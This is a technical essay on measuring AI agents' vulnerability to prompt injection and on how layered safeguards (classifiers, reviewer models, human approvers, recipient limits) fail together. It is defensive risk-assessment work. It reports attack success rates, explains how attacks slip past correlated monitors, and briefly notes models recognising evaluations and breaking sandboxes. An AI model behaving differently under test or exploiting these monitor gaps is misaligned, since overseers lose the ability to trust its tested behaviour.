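The competition results for Claude Opus 4.5 can be stated per attempt, per scenario or per attacker. Participants succeeded in 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts, or roughly 60 times, and those successes covered 13 of 37 scenarios (35%). These figures don't determine the share of attackers who succeeded. Most models attracted between 130 and 160 participants. If 145 people attacked Opus 4.5, the share who succeeded could range from 0.7%, if one person found every successful attack, to 41%, if 60 different people each found one.

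A company that expects 20 attackers a year and multiplies that number by a 0.5% attack success rate assumes that each attacker will try only once.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports a similar gap. In an earlier competition, almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models, and just over 62,000 (3.4%) succeeded. On a subset of the material from that competition, a single query broke 20% to 60% of the tested behaviours, depending on the model, and ten queries broke nearly 100% for most models.

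Converting a success rate per attempt into a rate per task requires some knowledge of how success rates vary between tasks. This variation matters for the same reason it did when an attacker resent one planted instruction. Few published results include enough detail for this conversion.

### Published results in 2026

Gray Swan has turned attacks from its competitions into a fixed benchmark. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 describes a version with 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios. Gray Swan selected attacks that transferred well between models, so the set is harder than a random selection of attempts, but the attacks do not adapt to the model under test. The Claude models ran with their standard blocking classifiers but without safeguards specific to prompt injection. In some scenarios, a classifier passed the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so Fable 5.1's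 score partly reflects that model. Anthropic believes Gray Swan tests other developers' models through their public services, which may or may not include extra safeguards.

In December 2026 Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which publishes results for many models and keeps the test items private to keep them out of training data. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives the best and worst results for prompt injection within 15 attacks, and UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* specifies that the attacks were all different.

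OpenAI instead used an automated attacker called GPT-Red, a model it trained through self-play to generate attacks, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. For earlier Claude models, Digital Applied (2026) cites a result from the Fable 5 system card, and VentureBeat reports results for Opus 4.6. The table lists these tests alongside the competition.

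| Test | Attempts | Attacker | Safeguards | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan tracker, December 2026 | Up to 15 | Fixed attacks | May differ between developers | 2.3% (Gemini 4 Argon) to 94.3% (Nemotron 3.5 Super VL) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, planted content, August 2026 | 1 | Trained attacking model | Unclear | 3.77% |
| Claude Fable 5, coding, June 2026 | 200 per scenario | Adaptive | Unclear | 0.41% |
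| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, February 2026 | 1 | Unclear | Off | 17.8% |
| Same | 200 | Unclear | Off | 78.6% |
| Same | 200 | Unclear | On | 57.1% |
| Public competition, 13 models | 1 | People who adapted | Mainly the model's own training | 0.5% to 8.5% |

The 2.3% for Gemini 4 Argon and the 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol cannot be compared directly, because the first allows 15 attacks and the second only one. If every task were equally vulnerable, 15 attempts at 3.77% each would succeed at least once 44% of the time. If attacks always succeeded on a few tasks and never on the rest, the figure would stay at 3.77%. Similarly, 2.3% within 15 attacks could mean anything from 0.15% to 2.3% per attack. Fable 5's 0.41% is even harder to interpret. If it is a share of scenarios, it already includes all 200 attempts, but if it is a rate per attempt, the attacker could have succeeded in as many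 as 56% of scenarios by the last one.

The kind of attack and the kind of agent matter at least as much. TechRepublic reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks, in which a user tries to override the model's higher-priority instructions. Its failure rate was about 75 times as high for planted content, which is the threat to the email assistant. VentureBeat reports no success in 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 in a constrained coding environment, whereas the same number of attempts through a graphical interface usually succeeded. TechRepublic adds that OpenAI's percentages measure successful attempts in OpenAI's own test environments, not the probability of a breach in production.

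A measured attack success rate of zero does not establish that attacks never succeed. The Decoder reports that attacks on browser agents using Claude Opus 5 failed in all 129 test scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, the 95% upper confidence bound on the success rate would be 2.3%.

Newer models may also recognise tests more often. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 more often voiced suspicion that they were being evaluated than any other recent Claude model did. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real settings harder to predict.

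### Measuring effort instead

Testers can report how many attempts, hours or dollars they needed for their first success, rather than a percentage. Makers of safes have long used a similar measure. A TL-15 rating means that testers with common tools failed to get into the safe within 15 minutes of working time.

Knowing how much effort an attack took helps the assistant's owner judge who might carry it out. If experts needed three days to cause a disclosure, a casual spammer probably won't manage it, but a criminal group that wants the customer database might. The owner can compare the cost of three days' expert work with what the records are worth to a thief. The owner can't make that comparison from a success rate of 0.5%, because 200 attempts could take a minute or a month.

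However, a first success is a single observation and depends heavily on luck. With a 0.5% chance per attempt, the first success takes 200 attempts on average, but in about one test in 20 it comes within the first five attempts or after about 740. Several teams working separately would give a better estimate, at several times the cost. A team that gives up after 40 hours has shown only that it needed more than 40 hours.

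The first attacker's effort is also a poor guide to the next attacker's. In the competition, one participant's 63 nearly identical attacks worked across 21 scenarios and nine models. Anthropic points out in the Fable 5.1 card that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes. If an attack takes a week to develop and a minute to copy, the difficulty of developing it may protect the company only until somebody shares it. Automated attackers such as GPT-Red make effort an even weaker measure, because they replace hours of expert work with computing time, which the attacker can buy in bulk.

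People can also disagree about whether an attack succeeded. SecurityWeek reports that when a researcher offered examples as evidence against Claude Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic concluded that some of the outputs had not come from the model and that the others contained only general, publicly available information. In tests of the assistant, the unique codes in the invented customer records would settle most such disputes.

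The best report would give the share of tasks on which the attackers had succeeded after 1, 10 and 100 attempts, along with the hours they spent and their experience. Measuring effort makes the frequency of attacks easier to reason about, but the owner would still have to estimate how many real attackers are willing to make that effort.

### A lower limit and a comparison

Suppose testers make 200 different attacks on the assistant, with all three controls switched on, and cause 12 disclosures. If the 200 attacks are a fair sample of what this team can produce, the team's success rate is at least about 3.5%, at 95% confidence. A more skilled team could do better, so 3.5% is a lower limit on the assistant's vulnerability to a capable attacker. The limit doesn't apply to all the attacks that will arrive, because many may be cruder. If the company expects 240 attacks a year of the quality tested,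 it should expect at least eight disclosures a year from them.

If all 200 attacks had failed, the 95% upper bound on the success rate would be 1.5%, but only for attacks by that team. A series of failed attacks therefore cannot justify a low likelihood rating the way a long series of ordinary emails handled without failure can.

Attack tests are more useful for comparing versions. The Decoder reports that the attack success rate within 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark fell from 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Opus 5.5 did as well as or better than Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test reported. Such results suggest that an upgrade probably helps, even if we don't know how many attacks will arrive.

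The comparison is fair only if the testers treat both versions alike and judge success the same way. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) measured how often attacks got models to comply with harmful requests, using another model as the judge. When they required ten harmful verdicts in a row instead of one, success rates fell by 12 to 24 percentage points. The fall came entirely from randomness in the judge and disappeared when they set the judge's temperature to zero. They used only ten prompts, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The ranking of the attacks stayed the same, which suggests that this kind of noise affects comparisons less than absolute rates.

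Attack success rates also depend on which model the attacks were developed against. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* notes that attacks developed against more robust models often worked on less robust ones, but not the other way around. The 44 attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models, while none of the attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. A test built from attacks on a weak model will therefore make a strong one look almost invulnerable. Anthropic reports the opposite distortion. Models that participants targeted in a competition score worse on the resulting benchmark because the attacks are better suited to them, so Anthropic now leaves those models out of its comparisons.

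Two fair tests of the same model can give different results. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Claude Haiku 5.5 largely matched Anthropic's frontier models against adaptive attackers in coding and computer use. On Gray Swan's benchmark, Haiku 5.5 was less resistant than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, mostly because of attacks through graphical interfaces. Most of these tests excluded the extra safeguards that Anthropic uses in production. An assistant that works only with email and databases might lose little resistance by using the smaller model, but its owner would have to test that with the assistant's own tools and controls.

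For such a test, the team should send the same attacks to both versions and look at the cases where the results differ. Suppose the company rewrites the reviewer's prompt and repeats the 200 attacks. Of the 12 that caused a disclosure before, nine now fail, while two that used to fail now succeed. If the rewrite had made no difference, a split at least this favourable would occur about 3% of the time, so the new prompt is probably better against these attacks. The testers should then spend as long developing attacks against the new version as they spent on the old one. CAISI found the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet significantly more robust than its predecessor against known attacks, but the 81% success rate it reported came from attacks written for the upgrade.

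## Combining controls that each fail some of the time

Testers can measure the joint miss rate, the share of harmful cases that every control lets through, by attacking the assistant with all its controls switched on. Many teams have only a separate miss rate for each control, from a vendor or their own tests, and multiply these to estimate the joint rate. If the classifier misses 10% of attacks and the reviewer misses 5%, this gives 0.5%. The true rate could be as high as 5%, because controls often miss the same attacks.

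### What multiplication assumes

Multiplication is correct only if the misses are independent. In this case, the reviewer would have to miss 5% of the attacks that got past the classifier, just as it misses 5% of attacks in general. The formula that always holds is:

joint miss rate = classifier's miss rate × reviewer's miss rate on the attacks that the classifier missed

Testing the reviewer separately on a general set of attacks does not measure how often it catches the attacks that get past the classifier.

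Without that number, the separate miss rates only set limits on the joint miss rate. Out of 1,000 attacks, the classifier misses 100 and the reviewer misses 50. Any attack that gets past both must be among the reviewer's 50, so the joint miss rate is at most 5%. It is 5% if all 50 are also among the classifier's 100, and zero if none are. For any miss rates p and q, the joint miss rate lies between max(0, p + q − 1) and the smaller of p and q. Mathematicians call these limits Fréchet bounds.

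Where the true value lies depends on the correlation ρ between the misses. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* gives the exact relationship:

joint miss rate = pq + ρ√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q))

For miss rates of 10% and 5%, a correlation of 0.1 raises the joint miss rate from 0.5% to 1.2%, and a correlation of 0.3 raises it to 2.5%. The highest possible correlation for this pair is 0.69, at which the joint miss rate reaches its 5% limit. Even a correlation too weak to notice in a small test can double the residual risk. The second control may still be worth having, since at a correlation of 0.3 it stops three-quarters of what the classifier misses.

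### Why the same attacks get past several controls

Two controls can have correlated misses without sharing any code or training data, simply because some attacks are harder to recognise than others.

Suppose 90% of attacks are easy and 10% are hard. The classifier and the reviewer each miss 1% of the easy attacks and 50% of the hard ones, and their misses are independent within each group. Each control misses 5.9% of attacks overall, so multiplying the two rates gives an expected joint miss rate of 0.35%. The true rate is 0.9 × 1% × 1% + 0.1 × 50% × 50%, or 2.5%, about seven times as high. It is higher because 85% of the attacks that get past the classifier are hard, which raises the reviewer's miss rate from 5.9% on all attacks to about 43% on the ones the classifier missed.

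Adding controls of the same kind helps less than multiplying their miss rates would suggest. A third control with the same weaknesses would halve the joint miss rate to 1.25%, whereas multiplying the three individual miss rates gives 0.02%.

Eckhardt and Lee published the general version of this argument in 1985, for programs that separate teams write to the same specification. Let θ(x) be the chance that a randomly chosen program fails on input x. The average of θ over all inputs is the failure rate p. The chance that two programs both fail is the average of θ², which equals p² plus Var(θ), the variance of θ across inputs. In the example, p² is 0.35% and the variance is 2.16%, which add up to 2.5%. A variance is never negative, so in this model the chance that both programs fail is at least p², the result of multiplying their failure rates. It equals p² only if every input is equally difficult.

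Littlewood and Miller extended the model in 1989 to programs developed by different methods, which may find different inputs hard. The joint failure rate is then pq + Cov(θ_A, θ_B), where the covariance measures whether the inputs that are hard for method A are also hard for method B, and can be negative. If the classifier's hard 10% and the reviewer's hard 10% were entirely different attacks, each control would still miss 5.9% of attacks, but both would miss only 0.11%. Teams therefore have good reason to combine controls that work in different ways, but they still have to find out whether the hard cases differ. According to *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Littlewood and Miller also argued that turning a specification into code creates correlations among the programs.

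### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Engineers once hoped that programs written by separate teams would fail independently, so that a majority vote would be far more reliable than any one program. Knight and Leveson tested this in the 1980s in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification for a simple anti-missile system. Knight and Leveson ran each program on a million random test cases and compared its output with that of a carefully checked reference program.

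Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the cases. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would be expected to fail together on about 126 cases. They did so on 1,255, about ten times as many, and on two of those cases eight programs failed at once.

Some pairs were much worse than the average. One program from Virginia failed 2,297 times and one from California failed 936 times. If their failures had been independent, they would have failed together about twice. They failed together 325 times, although the programmers worked at opposite ends of the country.

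About half of all the faults occurred in more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gave wrong answers when the computer rounded the numbers. More than one programmer forgot that three points on a straight line can form an angle of 180 degrees as well as zero. Knight and Leveson blamed gaps in the programmers' knowledge of geometry and numerical analysis, not the specification.

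Knight and Leveson cautioned that their result applied to one small program. It showed that multiple versions may be less reliable than they would be if their failures were independent, not that they are useless. Supporters of the method criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson published a reply. A partial replication by Hatton also failed to find independence, according to *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*.

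### Shared errors between language models

Language models have more in common than those students did, since developers train them on much of the same text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies. A better reviewer from a second vendor may therefore be less independent than it appears.

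The 60% can't serve as a joint miss rate, because a control that either blocks or passes a message can be wrong about a harmful one in only one way, by passing it. The 60% does suggest that models share misconceptions. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gives a figure closer to a joint miss rate. It tested 15 models, and all 15 were wrong on 1.6% of the questions. If each had been wrong half the time, independently of the others, that figure would have been 0.003%.

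The rule for combining verdicts also matters. In the same test, a majority vote of the 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, less often than the best single model (90.5%). If any one control can block a message, only one has to recognize a harmful message to stop it, but a false alarm from any of them blocks a legitimate one. Two reviewers that each wrongly block 2% of legitimate messages could together block up to 4%, or 4,800 of the assistant's tasks a year.

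Some companies use the same model as agent and reviewer. *SEAM* (2026) tested this with agents that operate a computer through its screen. In one of five configurations, the agent carried out 78 of 445 harmful tasks. The same model, shown the same view and asked whether to proceed, approved 12 of the 445. If the two failures were independent, they would coincide on about two tasks, but they coincided on nine. Across the five configurations, the overlap was 1.2 to 4.3 times the number expected under independence. Even so, the model's review would have stopped 69 of the 78 harmful tasks in that one configuration.

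### Rules and models on the same 560 actions

The most useful measurements for the assistant come from Chenglin Yang's *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026). Yang ran every control on the same 560 agent actions, all of which a good control should block. One control was a set of 174 rules that search the text of an action for dangerous patterns, and the others were language models acting as judges. The table compares the observed joint miss rates with the products of the individual miss rates, counting a request for human review as a miss.

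| Controls | If independent | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Rules and Claude Opus | 1.5% | 1.3% (7 actions) |
| Rules and Claude Haiku | 1.9% | 2.5% (14) |
| Claude Haiku and Claude Opus | 1.5% | 6.3% (35) |
| GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku | 1.3% | 5.5% (31) |
| Four language models | 0.03% | 3.4% (19) |
| Rules and four language models | 0.004% | 0.4% (2) |

Multiplying the individual failure rates predicted the combined failure rate fairly well for the rules paired with one model, but badly for pairs of models, including pairs from different companies. For all four models together, the prediction was wrong by a factor of more than 100. Yang also totaled the results across all four possible sets of three models, and found that adding the rules stopped 86 of the remaining harmful actions, while adding the fourth model stopped 22.

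This does not prove that rules and models fail independently. Yang set a statistical test of independence in advance, and the data did not pass it because 560 actions were too few to rule out a moderate dependence. On another research team's commands, where every control missed most cases, the failures of rules and models were clearly dependent, though less so than the failures of different models.

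Independence also does not make up for a high miss rate. The rules missed about 6% of the actions in the two areas that their developers had worked on, but 53% in cloud systems, a third area that the rules did not cover. An independent control that misses half the cases only halves the residual risk. Adding rules for cloud systems cut the overall miss rate of the rules by a fifth, but it would have changed nothing for a company using any three of the models, because those models already stopped every action that the new rules caught.

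IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, allows for such dependence with a common-cause factor β, the share of a component's failures that also affect its backup. For two controls with the same miss rate p, the joint miss rate is roughly βp + ((1 − β)p)². If each misses 10% and β is 10%, the result is 1.8%, compared with 1% if they failed independently. To reproduce the 6.3% that Yang observed for Claude Haiku and Claude Opus, β would have to be about 48%. An assessor combining two language models without joint test results could use a β of 50% as a rough starting point. That figure rests on a single study of commands and code, so it may not fit email.

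Nobody attacked the controls during Yang's tests, but *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* tested seven safeguards around small language models against attacks that adapted to each defence. Wherever the data allowed a comparison, the residual risk calculated from separate tests was lower than the measured risk of the whole set. The calculation also put false refusals at 60%, but the actual figure was 83%. One classifier let through 3% of one kind of attack and 19% of another. The dependence between controls, like the miss rate of each one, can change when the attackers change.

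### Calculating the worst case

An assessor who does not know the correlation can assume the worst one. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that does this for an agent's whole run. The monitor starts with probabilities, such as the chance that a file is confidential or that a redaction tool fails, and rules for how data moves from one file to another. Before each action, it calculates the highest probability of a policy violation that these inputs allow under any correlation, and blocks the action if that probability reaches a threshold.

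In one example, an agent redacts file A, merges the result with file B and sends the merged file to an outside company. File A has a 90% chance of being confidential, file B has a 20% chance, and the redaction tool fails 10% of the time. The redacted text is confidential only if A was confidential and the tool failed, which has a probability of at most 10%, the smaller of 90% and 10%. The merged file is confidential if either part is, which has a probability of at most 10% + 20% = 30%. Assuming independence gives 9% for the redacted text and 27.2% for the merged file. A company that blocks anything at 30% or above would block the merged file if it used the worst-case figure and send it if it assumed independence.

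The gap is much larger when the agent repeats a step. If the redaction tool misses a kind of personal data on its first pass, it will miss it again on the second, so the failure rate of two passes is still 10%, not 1%.

An exact calculation has to consider every combination of true and false facts, and each added fact doubles the number of combinations. Solko-Breslin and colleagues instead track only single facts and pairs, and they prove that their bound is never below the true worst case. On tasks from two agent benchmarks, computing this bound took 0.2 to 0.3 seconds on average.

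The monitor seems to block little legitimate work, since at least 98% of its blocks were correct. It also stopped every action it should have. In a simulation that assumed independence, 8% to 40% of those actions got through. Part of the difference arose because the simulation drew probabilities from the middle of their ranges. When it used the upper ends, 4% to 17% got through.

Solko-Breslin and colleagues counted a block as correct if the exact worst-case probability was above the threshold, whether or not any data would have leaked. In the example above, blocking the merged file would count as correct even if the true probability were 27.2%. They also used random numbers for the probabilities of sensitive files and redaction failures. The results therefore show that the monitor comes close to the exact worst case, but not how many useful messages it would block at a company.

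On long runs, that loss could be large. If an agent merges 50 files, each with a 2% chance of being confidential, the worst-case bound on the chance that at least one is confidential is 100%. If the files were independent, that chance would be 64%. Solko-Breslin and colleagues acknowledge that their bound can approach 100% as a run gets longer.

The method also requires that attackers, even if they take over the agent, cannot make controls such as the redaction tool or the detector fail more often. Solko-Breslin and colleagues suggest that this holds if the tools process only trusted input or can resist manipulation, but they leave it to others to check. The assumption is reasonable for accidental disclosures by the assistant, but for prompt injection it fails at the first control, because the classifier reads text that the attacker wrote to get past it. If the classifier's miss rate rises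 from 10% to 80% under attack, a bound calculated from the 10% no longer holds.

### When a formula multiplies control effects

The opposite approach is to give each control a benefit factor and multiply them. Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk*, propose a formula called FRIESA-K:

residual risk = (F × R × E × S × A) / K

The numerator combines how often the threat occurs (F), whether it can reach the system (R), how easily it can exploit the system (E), how severe the final outcome is (S) and how far the harm spreads (A). K, the effect of the controls, is the probability of a catastrophe without them divided by the probability with them. If the controls cut the probability from 50% to 5%, K is 10.

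Karim and colleagues let users multiply the factors of individual controls to get K only when the effects are approximately separable, and require them to model overlapping controls jointly. In the earlier example, a control that misses 5.9% of attacks has a factor of about 17, so multiplying the factors of two such controls would give a K of 287. The true K is 40 because the two controls share the same hard cases, so multiplying would make the residual risk look about seven times too small.

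The formula gives a residual risk score of 2,563,283 for a warehouse robot and 966,412 for a financial-services agent. Karim and colleagues state that they have not calibrated these scores to money or physical harm and that readers should only compare them with one another. They also leave measuring the inputs to future work. A manager could easily mistake 2.6 million for dollars, but the score supports neither a loss estimate nor a likelihood. Solko-Breslin and colleagues use the same kind of uncertain inputs and get a wider but more meaningful answer, because their result is a limit on a probability.

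### Human approval as a control

A person who approves an agent's actions also misses some that should be blocked, and researchers can measure how often. Yet companies often add an approver and treat the remaining risk as close to zero.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers who worked with a coding agent. In each session, one permission request contained a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers refused it, so human approval missed 86% of the dangerous commands. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands and missed 11%.

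In the head-to-head counts, the classifier missed 116 commands, and the testers caught six of those. Both missed the other 110, compared with about 100 if their misses had been independent. Adding human approval to the classifier therefore cut the miss rate only from 11.0% to 10.4%.

Anthropic published these figures to support a decision to replace human approval with its classifier. The testers also worked in a test environment, where nothing of their own was at risk. An employee who knows the customers and sees five messages a day might do much better, but a company that claims this should test it. Users of the coding agent approve 97% of requests in normal use, but that rate cannot replace such a test because most of those requests are harmless.

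Other evidence suggests why people miss so much. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of file problems involving agents and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the request showed a command without showing what it would do to the user's files. Someone approving the assistant's mail would face the same difficulty if the screen showed an attachment's name but not whose records it contained.

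A person who had to approve a message for each of the assistant's 10,000 monthly tasks would see nearly 500 every working day. Companies therefore tend to send only doubtful cases to a person, so the reviewing model's miss rate depends on what that person does. In Yang's tests, GPT-5.5 asked for human review of 47 of the 560 harmful actions. If the person stopped all 47, as a vendor assumes when it counts every request for review as a success, the miss rate would be 1.4%. If the person approved them all, it would be 9.8%, and if the person caught 13.6% of them, the rate in Anthropic's experiment, it would be 8.7%.

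A company can test its own approvers by planting invented disclosures among the messages they see. It should also include legitimate messages, because an approver who refuses everything would catch every disclosure. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) uses this kind of design. Each of 80 people decided whether to approve 12 actions, some unsafe and some legitimate, using one of four approval screens. Two screens showed the same facts in different arrangements, and the other two showed less information.

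### Limits that close a path

A deterministic limit can reduce the probability of a specific failure to zero, which no number of classifiers can do. If the assistant's mail server rejects every address not on the recipient list, the assistant cannot email records to an unlisted address, no matter what an attacker writes. The assessor does not need a miss rate or a correlation for that path.

Multiplying the miss rates of the list and the reviewer can understate the risk, because the list doesn't block harmful messages to the addresses on it, and the reviewer may miss more of those messages than others. Suppose 80% of the assistant's harmful messages would go to unlisted addresses and 20% to listed ones, such as other customers. A message to a real customer looks more ordinary than one to a stranger, so the reviewer might miss 15% of the messages to listed addresses and 2.5% of the rest. The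 reviewer would then miss 5% overall, and 3% of harmful messages would get past both controls. Multiplying the list's 20% miss rate by the reviewer's 5% gives only 1%. Attackers may also learn about the list and register as customers. All their attempts would then go to listed addresses, and the reviewer would miss 15% of them.

The assessor should therefore remove the closed path from the calculation and measure the remaining controls only on cases that the limit allows. The company can also look for a limit that closes the remaining path. For instance, the database could return only the records of the customer whose email the assistant is answering. Even if an attacker controlled the assistant completely, it couldn't send another customer's records because it would never have them. That limit would depend on identifying the sender correctly.

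Some deterministic controls are not limits in this sense. The rules in Yang's study always give the same verdict on the same action, but they block only known dangerous patterns, so they miss some dangerous actions. Their miss rate reached 53% in unfamiliar cases. A recipient list blocks every recipient that nobody has approved, so an attacker gains nothing by finding a new wording.

All this depends on correct configuration. Users of Anthropic's coding agent can write rules that let it run certain commands without asking permission. In June 2026, 5% of active command-line users had a rule that allowed any command, and another 43% had rules that were practically equivalent, such as one that let the agent run any Python program. The software applied those rules exactly as written, but they limited almost nothing. Broad rules are tempting because they are convenient. Anthropic's *How we built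 Claude Code auto mode* calls isolating an agent's tools safe but high-maintenance, because somebody has to configure each new capability.

A configuration mistake, like the flaw operator B feared in the earlier example, affects every task in the same way. If there is a 2% chance that the recipient list contains a wildcard that permits any address, the path is either open to every message all year or closed to every message all year, so the 2% does not apply to each message separately. The company can reduce that uncertainty by inspecting the list, trying forbidden addresses after every change and recording who may edit it. These steps take far less work than measuring a miss rate of one in a million.

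### Running all the controls on the same cases

The best way to find the joint miss rate is to run every control on the same harmful cases and count the cases that all of them miss. In normal operation, the reviewer never sees an attack that the classifier has stopped, so for the test the team should set the classifier to record its verdict without blocking. Each attack then continues to the agent, and the agent's message reaches the reviewer. If the agent ignores the planted instruction, the reviewer has nothing to judge, and the team should record that outcome separately instead of crediting it to either control.

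The table shows what the team might find for 400 attacks that led the agent to write a harmful message, if the controls behave as in the example with easy and hard cases.

| | Reviewer blocks | Reviewer misses |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocks | 362 | 14 |
| Classifier misses | 14 | 10 |

Each control misses 24 of the 400, or 6%. Multiplying the two miss rates predicts between one and two joint misses, but the team finds ten, or 2.5%. The method for bounding a single miss rate gives a 95% upper bound of about 4.2% on the joint miss rate. People can also read the ten messages to find out what makes an attack hard for both controls to catch.

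A test of this size is good at revealing strong dependence but cannot establish independence. Even with no joint misses in 400 cases, the upper bound would be 0.75%, more than twice the 0.35% that multiplication predicts. Supporting 0.35% would take about 860 cases without a joint miss, as many as if the team had never tested the controls separately. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli made the same objection about very reliable software. They argued that experiments could not justify assuming independence at such low failure rates, and that the arguments for simply assuming it were too weak.

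The count is valid only for the attacks and model versions tested. In Yang's data, one version of Claude Sonnet missed 21 of the 560 harmful actions and a later version missed 95, though the two ran under somewhat different conditions. During one collection, the provider also answered 50 of 112 batches of requests to Claude Opus with an older model than the one Yang had requested, and usually only a log field showed the substitution. A team should therefore log which model gave each verdict and repeat the test when the model changes. It should also let testers attack all the controls together, since an attacker needs only one message that gets past all of them.

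If a team has only separate miss rates and no time for a joint test, it should use the lowest of them as the joint miss rate. For the classifier and reviewer at the start of this section, that is 5%, not 0.5%, and the 5% holds only for attacks like those in the reviewer's test.

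## Operating records and expert judgement as evidence of likelihood

Testers have to imitate the emails and attackers that the assistant will face. Once the assistant is in service, it faces real ones, and the company can count actual disclosures. But the company can count only the disclosures that somebody notices, and the count means little without the number of tasks the assistant performed. Where records are insufficient, assessors rely on their own judgement or that of whoever designed their scoring scheme.

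### Counts without denominators

In October 2025 the AI Incident Database, a public collection, held 1,200 incidents drawn from 5,300 reports, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026). Nobody knows how many uses of AI produced them. If ten of the incidents were disclosures by email assistants, the failure rate would be 1 in 100,000 if the assistants had done a million tasks, and 1 in 100 million if they had done a billion. Reports also arrive days to months after the event, so a low count for a recent quarter may rise later.

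*The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026) identifies self-driving cars as the one field of AI where this problem largely does not exist, because regulators can obtain both crashes and miles driven. In other fields, even the choice of denominator is open. For AI in hospitals, Santoro considers counting model outputs, clinical decisions informed by AI, or patient visits. For the email assistant, one disclosure in a month is 1 in 10,000 tasks, or 1 in 80,000 model calls if each task takes eight calls. A vendor could make the product seem eight times as safe by quoting the second figure.

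Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that raw incident counts depend on how often each use causes harm, how much use there is and how readily people report harm. They tried to separate these factors for chatbot conversations in which American users sought support about self-harm. They estimated that these conversations rose from 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025, while harmful or inadequate responses rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, so the share of conversations that went wrong fell from 60% to 33%. The estimates apply OpenAI's published figures to every other chatbot, and they calculated only a 59% probability that harm per conversation had fallen while use rose. Cases of the same kind in the AI Incident Database rose from two to at least 10,014, but almost all of the increase came from two entries that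 each summarised many conversations.

The likelihood of an attack is even harder to judge. Mengesha and colleagues found that cyberattacks could not be classified, because attackers do not announce their attempts and failed attacks go unreported. The assistant's owner can at least count the planted emails that the classifier catches.

### What a control's log leaves out

Suppose the reviewer of outgoing messages blocks 30 messages in a month, and people later confirm that all 30 would have been disclosures. Its log would look the same whether it had caught 30 of 31 disclosures or 30 of 300. If it blocks only 15 the next month, the drop could mean that fewer attacks arrived or that the reviewer got worse.

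Even a high number of blocks may not show that a control is stopping dangerous actions. Anthropic reports that its classifier blocked an action in about 10% of coding sessions at the software company Gusto, and treats this as evidence that the classifier is effective without slowing legitimate tasks. In an earlier test on its own employees' traffic, Anthropic found that the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. At that rate, a session of 26 harmless actions has about a 10% chance of at least one wrongful block, so wrongful blocks alone could account for the Gusto figure.

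To estimate the misses, people have to read a random sample of what the control let through. If the assistant writes one message per task, 9,970 of the month's 10,000 messages went out. Suppose staff read 1,000 of them and find two disclosures. The same proportion of all 9,970 would be about 20, so the reviewer missed roughly 20 of 50 harmful messages, or 40%. With only two disclosures in the sample, the 95% interval is wide, from about 2 to 72 missed disclosures, or a miss rate of 7% to 71%.

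If staff find no missed disclosures in 1,000, the bound for a series with no failures still allows about 30 that month. A review of this size can't support a low likelihood rating, although it can reveal a bad control.

Staff will find more disclosures if they start with suspicious messages. A simple program could pick out, say, 500 messages that mention a customer other than the addressee. Suppose staff read all 500 and find three disclosures, then read 500 of the remaining 9,470 at random and find none. The unread messages could still contain up to 57 more. The company needs the targeted reading to find faults it can fix and the random reading to put an upper limit on how many disclosures remain. It should also test its readers by planting disclosures, as it would test a grader or an approver.

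A collection of known failures is a poor substitute for a random sample. Anthropic also tested its classifier on 52 dangerous actions from real sessions and found that it missed 17%. Each action was in the set because an employee had refused it or somebody had flagged it afterwards. Dangerous actions that nobody noticed were therefore left out, and the classifier may well miss more of those. Even if the sample had been random, its small size would leave the miss rate uncertain, between roughly 8% and 30%.

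BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a stress test in which the same product let through 115 of 142 overreaching actions, or 81%. The testers had deliberately placed authorised and unauthorised targets next to each other. Both figures can be right because each applies to a different mix of cases. The assistant's owner needs the rate for the mix that the assistant produces, and can measure it only from the assistant's own traffic.

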